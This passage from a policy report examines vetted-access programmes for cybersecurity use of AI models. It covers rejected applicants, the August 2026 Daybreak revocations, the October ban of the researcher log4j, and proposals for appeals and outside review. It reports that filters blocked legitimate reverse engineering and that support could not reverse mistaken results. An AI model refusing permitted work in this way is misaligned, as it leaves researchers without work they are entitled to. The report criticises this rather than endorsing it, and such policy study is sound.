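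There is some evidence that defenders used their early access. Mediafax quotes a social-media post about a study of 13 large American companies that had early access to Mythos. According to the post, early access raised the number of flaws they disclosed by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra per company each month on a base of 29. That estimate used 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not get Mythos, as the control group. The estimated gain fell to about 40% when the control group was 26 large companies outside China, which is the fairer comparison. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been improving faster anyway, and the study counted flaws disclosed rather than flaws fixed.

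Finding a flaw helps only once users receive the fix. Until then, publishing the fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. Access checks on closed models did not prevent this because GLM-5.3 was free to download.

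Defenders are also running short of people. In October, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", strained incident responders. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to patch the internet. He also expected vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If he is right, a delay of four to seven months won't be long enough to clear the backlog.

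The delay therefore helps most where defenders can patch quickly, as a browser maker or cloud provider can. Those companies are also the most likely to pass a verification check and so get the strongest models first. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours. It recommends replacing or disconnecting internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and no check on AI users can give the owners of those systems enough time to make them safe.

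## Refusals, revocations and appeals

In the screening calculation, the check rejected 1,980 honest applicants. A researcher rejected this way has to appeal to the same company, and her chances depend on whether it gives a reason and whether anyone there can reverse the decision.

After approving a researcher, the company can still withdraw her access or close her whole account. The table shows how she can object, according to both companies' help pages and Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese guide to contesting account bans.

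| Decision | How to object | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rejects a Daybreak applicant | Try again, if the verification page offers another attempt | None published |
| Anthropic rejects an applicant | Reapply after seven days | Target of two days at the lowest tier, two weeks at the middle one |
| OpenAI closes an account | Appeal through a link in the email or an online form | No uniform limit |
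| Anthropic closes an account | Sign in to the closed account, if the system allows it, and fill in an appeal form | No uniform limit |

Anthropic's rule that rejected applicants wait seven days before reapplying suits those who left something out. The company recommends reapplying with stronger evidence or after something has changed, and checking for simple mistakes such as using the wrong account. A bug bounty hunter rejected by mistake would wait the seven days, plus about two more days for an answer, and would probably send the same evidence to the same company. A testing firm wrongly refused the middle tier would lose about three weeks even if Anthropic met its response target, which it currently doesn't.

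Anthropic also has a form for reporting requests its filters blocked by mistake. Reports may help the company adjust the filters, but a user with a deadline still has to find another way to do the work. Some complaints go through individual employees. In October Addy Osmani of Anthropic explained on X that the company had told Claude Code not to recreate existing video games. He invited anyone whose own work it refused to "send it my way", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026). That change concerned copyright, not security, and such an offer mostly helps people who happen to see it.

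Anthropic can withdraw or narrow a researcher's access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Although it needs a violation to act, Anthropic alone decides whether one has happened, much as it alone judges good faith under its disclosure policy. The clause doesn't provide for a warning or an outside review.

OpenAI gives more specific grounds for removing access. An individual can lose Daybreak by turning off the stronger sign-in setting, by having no qualifying hardware key, or by moving to a plan that doesn't qualify. Correcting the problem doesn't restore access automatically, because OpenAI reviews the application again and may refuse it. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026), a post on OpenAI's user forum, one researcher described losing access in July only because of a change of plan. In its email, OpenAI said to contact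 support about any error, but support replied that it couldn't override the verification result.

### The August 2026 revocations

Around 19 August, some approved users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, found they had lost access. Their accounts again showed the page that invites new users to start verification. One had passed the check on 11 August, another had had access for one day, and a third for more than a month. In another thread on the forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several wrote that they had received no warning.

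OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again, and that it had emailed them instructions. It didn't say how many users were affected or where they lived. The five affected users known to reporters all lived outside the United States and Europe.

In its forum reply, OpenAI attributed the loss of access to the technical issue. On its help page of 20 August, it wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. According to the help page, then, OpenAI itself removed the access after fixing the fault. That could mean the faulty process had approved people it should have rejected, for example in regions that Daybreak doesn't serve. It would also explain why OpenAI promised to review new applications under its current requirements but did not guarantee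 approval. But OpenAI did not give this explanation, and five people are too few to show that location decided who lost access.

Verifying again didn't work for everyone. One user wrote that OpenAI's system recorded a failure even though the identity check had succeeded, and that the system locked applicants out after three attempts. Another lost access to Daybreak Blue after using it for more than a month. Support confirmed that a technical issue at OpenAI was the cause and advised the user to reapply, but the new check found the user ineligible. Support then said it could not change this "definitive eligibility result" or restore the old approval, according to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). A third user exchanged more than 20 messages with an AI support assistant before learning that support could neither change the account's status nor explain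 it.

These are users' own accounts, and people whose access came back smoothly had less reason to post, so the threads don't show how many applicants OpenAI wrongly rejected. But OpenAI's written rules match the main complaint. Its August help page stated that verification "does not support retries or appeals" and that support could not override a result or give further details about it. On the same page, OpenAI apologised for the error and told affected users to reapply. Anyone who still had trouble could reply to the email.

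By late November OpenAI had softened the rule on retries. A rejected applicant may now try again if the verification page offers another attempt. Support still can't override the decision or discuss the checks behind it.

### The October 2026 account closure

In October a security researcher who uses the name log4j published a series of posts about a 2025 Samsung television whose advertisements had seemed suspiciously well targeted. The television's firmware, its built-in software, was encrypted, so log4j opened the set and gained full control through a port on the circuit board. The posts described an always-on voice service, software that recognises what is on the screen, and data going to Samsung and about 400 partners. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), nobody had independently verified these findings, and Samsung had not commented publicly.

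OpenAI disabled log4j's account on 23 October, about two days after the posts. Its email cited "Cyber Abuse" and included an appeal button, but did not identify the activity. log4j says the closure cost about $500. The researcher also says they used OpenAI's tools only to reverse engineer software on a local machine, not to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* gives a slightly different version, in which log4j used OpenAI's tools to hack the television.

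Despite the timing, there is little evidence that OpenAI banned log4j for publishing the research. log4j's post announcing the ban did not mention the television, and as of 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered it. Other people who used Codex for reverse engineering had reported bans since 12 October, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). An automated filter that reacted to any reverse engineering would also explain log4j's ban.

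On 26 October Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that a fix was coming. He added that Codex doesn't prohibit reverse engineering and that nobody should lose an account just for doing it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. His comments support log4j's complaint, though he was writing about the blocks in general. They give users little protection, because a banned user can't hold OpenAI to an engineer's post.

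On 24 October a user asked OpenAI to state publicly whether people may use an ordinary account to analyse firmware and take control of their own devices, or whether they need Daybreak. CafeF found no public reply. A clear answer in OpenAI's policy would let researchers know the limits before they start and give appeal reviewers a rule to apply.

Another user reported that an appeal was rejected by form letter in under an hour, while a third reported appealing several times and getting the account back after about 20 minutes. Neither report is independently confirmed, but if both are accurate, persistence may have mattered as much as the facts. An appeal is also hard to write when the email names only a category. log4j would have to guess which work OpenAI objected to before showing that it was lawful.

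A researcher who loses Daybreak access keeps her ChatGPT account and its chats, but if OpenAI closes the account, she may lose the history that could support her appeal. Kiến Thức advises users to export their data regularly. It also advises against opening a new account to get around a ban, since that may break the rules and harm the appeal.

Some researchers respond by switching to local or open-weight models. log4j had already been buying computers to run AI models at home, partly because Daybreak's restrictions interrupted the work so often, and bought three more after the ban. The researcher warned that this made sense only for people with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare. Smaller jobs may not need so much equipment. Matt Brown, a security consultant, used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank, IBTimes UK reported. Koebler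 (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, also expects the future of this kind of work to be in local and open-weight models.

### Who is left out

Many researchers who can't get access have no grounds for appeal because the company has applied its rules correctly. Freelancers are the clearest example, since both companies bar them from applying for their upper tiers. The difference in access grew with OpenAI's strongest models. In September the company planned to limit the most advanced cyber features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In late November approved individuals still faced the standard safeguards on Astra, although OpenAI was working to relax them.

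OpenAI can't approve anyone in a region that Daybreak doesn't serve, however good their record, although it described its aim as reaching "trusted defenders everywhere" when it expanded Daybreak in August. Its troubleshooting guide doesn't name the excluded regions. A security team in an excluded region can still buy ordinary ChatGPT access, but it gets more refusals from the same models than an approved team does.

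Anthropic requires a physical identity document, which excludes people who can't easily get one. It also asks that the name on an applicant's evidence match the applicant's own, so a bug bounty hunter who has published under a pseudonym for ten years may struggle to use her best evidence. OpenAI requires a security key and currently rejects two models, both made by TrustKey.

Some employees can't qualify for access as individuals through their work accounts. The rules for individuals require OpenAI's stronger sign-in setting, which isn't available to accounts that an employer manages or accounts on an email domain that a company has claimed. These employees must either use a separate personal account or persuade their employer to apply.

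New testing firms face a similar problem at Anthropic. A skilled tester who left a large company last month to work alone would have neither the year-old registration nor the second certified tester that Anthropic asks for when a firm has no other proof. She could look for a flaw that earns her company a credit, but she may need the kind of help she is applying for to find one.

The companies could report how many people these rules affect, but their guides to the programmes give no figures for applications, approvals or rejections, overall or by country. CafeF noted that OpenAI has not published figures on account closures like log4j's either. Google's count of more than 650 partners doesn't show how many organisations it turned away. The most useful figures would be the rejection rate in each country, the share of rejections that the company later reverses, and the typical time a reversal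 takes. A high reversal rate in one country, for example, would suggest that the identity check handles that country's documents badly.

### Outside review and shared standards

RUSI asked in a 2026 report what applicants can do if they are refused access. OpenAI sometimes lets them try again, and Anthropic lets them reapply after a week. In both programmes, the company that wrote the criteria also decides whether it applied them properly.

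In their 2024 safe-harbour paper, Longpre and colleagues called on companies that do their own vetting of AI testers to explain refusals and hear appeals. The same duties would suit companies that vet defenders. Longpre and colleagues also asked for published criteria and target times, which Anthropic has provided. OpenAI's rule that support may not discuss the checks behind a refusal is close to the opposite of what they recommended.

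An outside body could vet researchers in advance, as the 2024 paper suggested universities or non-profits might. If OpenAI's records had still failed in August, OpenAI could have restored the accounts from the body's own record of each approval. The independent body proposed in *Asymmetry by Design* could do this for defenders, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse is for people who report jailbreaks.

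An outside body could also hear appeals. To decide whether log4j broke the published rules, it would need OpenAI's record of the flagged requests and some evidence of who owned the television. Reviewing a professional tester's ban would be harder, because her chats might reveal unfixed flaws in a client's systems, and the client would have to agree to let the outside body see them.

Companies that expect to be blamed for their users' actions would probably resist binding decisions about their most dangerous models. Binding review is more plausible for the lowest tier, which has most of the individual applicants and where a mistaken approval does less damage. At the higher tiers, a panel could publish its opinion and leave the decision to the company.

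A shared standard would be easier to adopt, since each company could still make its own decisions. It might set a minimum content for refusal notices, a deadline for appeals and a common list of acceptable evidence. It would let researchers prepare one set of documents for every company and, as RUSI argued, make government pressure easier to resist. But a poor standard would do wider harm. If every company adopted a rule that only organisations may develop exploits, freelancers would have nowhere to apply.

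### Testing a right of appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic could both write a right of appeal into their policies that gives each rejected or banned user a specific reason, a review by a person who can change the decision, and an answer within a week.

The right would probably have helped the user who lost Daybreak Blue after more than a month of approved work. A reviewer could have compared the old approval with the new rejection and found out which was wrong. If the approval was wrong because the user lived in an excluded region, the reviewer would have upheld the rejection, but the user would have learned the reason and could have stopped reapplying.

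In log4j's case, OpenAI offered an appeal but gave no specific reason and had no published rule on reverse engineering. With that information, the researcher could have answered the charge directly, for instance by showing a receipt for the television.

Appeals are too slow for requests that filters block by mistake. Hugging Face finished analysing its attack logs in hours, so an appeal answered within a week would have come long after the emergency. The only practical remedies for mistaken blocks are better filters and approval in advance. Appeals also wouldn't help freelancers who apply for the upper tiers, because the rules would require reviewers to reject them again.

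Appeals would also let in some attackers. In the screening example, with its invented numbers, the check rejected 1,980 honest people and 98 attackers. If they all appealed and a careful reviewer approved 60% of the honest people and 2% of the attackers, 1,188 honest researchers and about 2 attackers would gain access. That is about 600 researchers for each attacker, so appeals would do more good than harm unless one attacker does at least about 600 times as much harm as one researcher does good.

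A reviewer who couldn't tell honest people from attackers and restored access to half of each group would admit 990 honest people and 49 attackers, or about 20 to one. The original check rejected honest people and attackers in that same ratio, so anyone who thought the check worthwhile would have to reject this appeal process. The benefit of an appeal therefore depends on evidence the original check didn't consider, such as a client's letter or a record of past work.

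The reviews would cost little for companies of this size. At half an hour each, 2,078 appeals would take one person about 26 weeks of full-time work. Attackers could add to the load by appealing repeatedly, so a company would need to limit attempts, as OpenAI's system reportedly did after three failures in August. Such a limit is fair only if the failures are the applicant's fault.

Explaining a refusal carries a different risk, because attackers could use the reasons to avoid detection. The company can reduce this risk by describing the conduct it objected to without explaining how its filter works. OpenAI could have told the log4j project that it objected to work on a particular program on a particular date, without revealing how the filter recognised that work.

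A written right of appeal would also require changes to the verification system. In August OpenAI's support staff agreed that a user had lost access through the company's own fault, but they had no way to restore it. OpenAI would have to let its reviewers see the evidence behind each result and change the result. Those reviewers would then become a target for bribery and fraud, so the company would need to record every change and have a second person approve reversals at the higher tiers.
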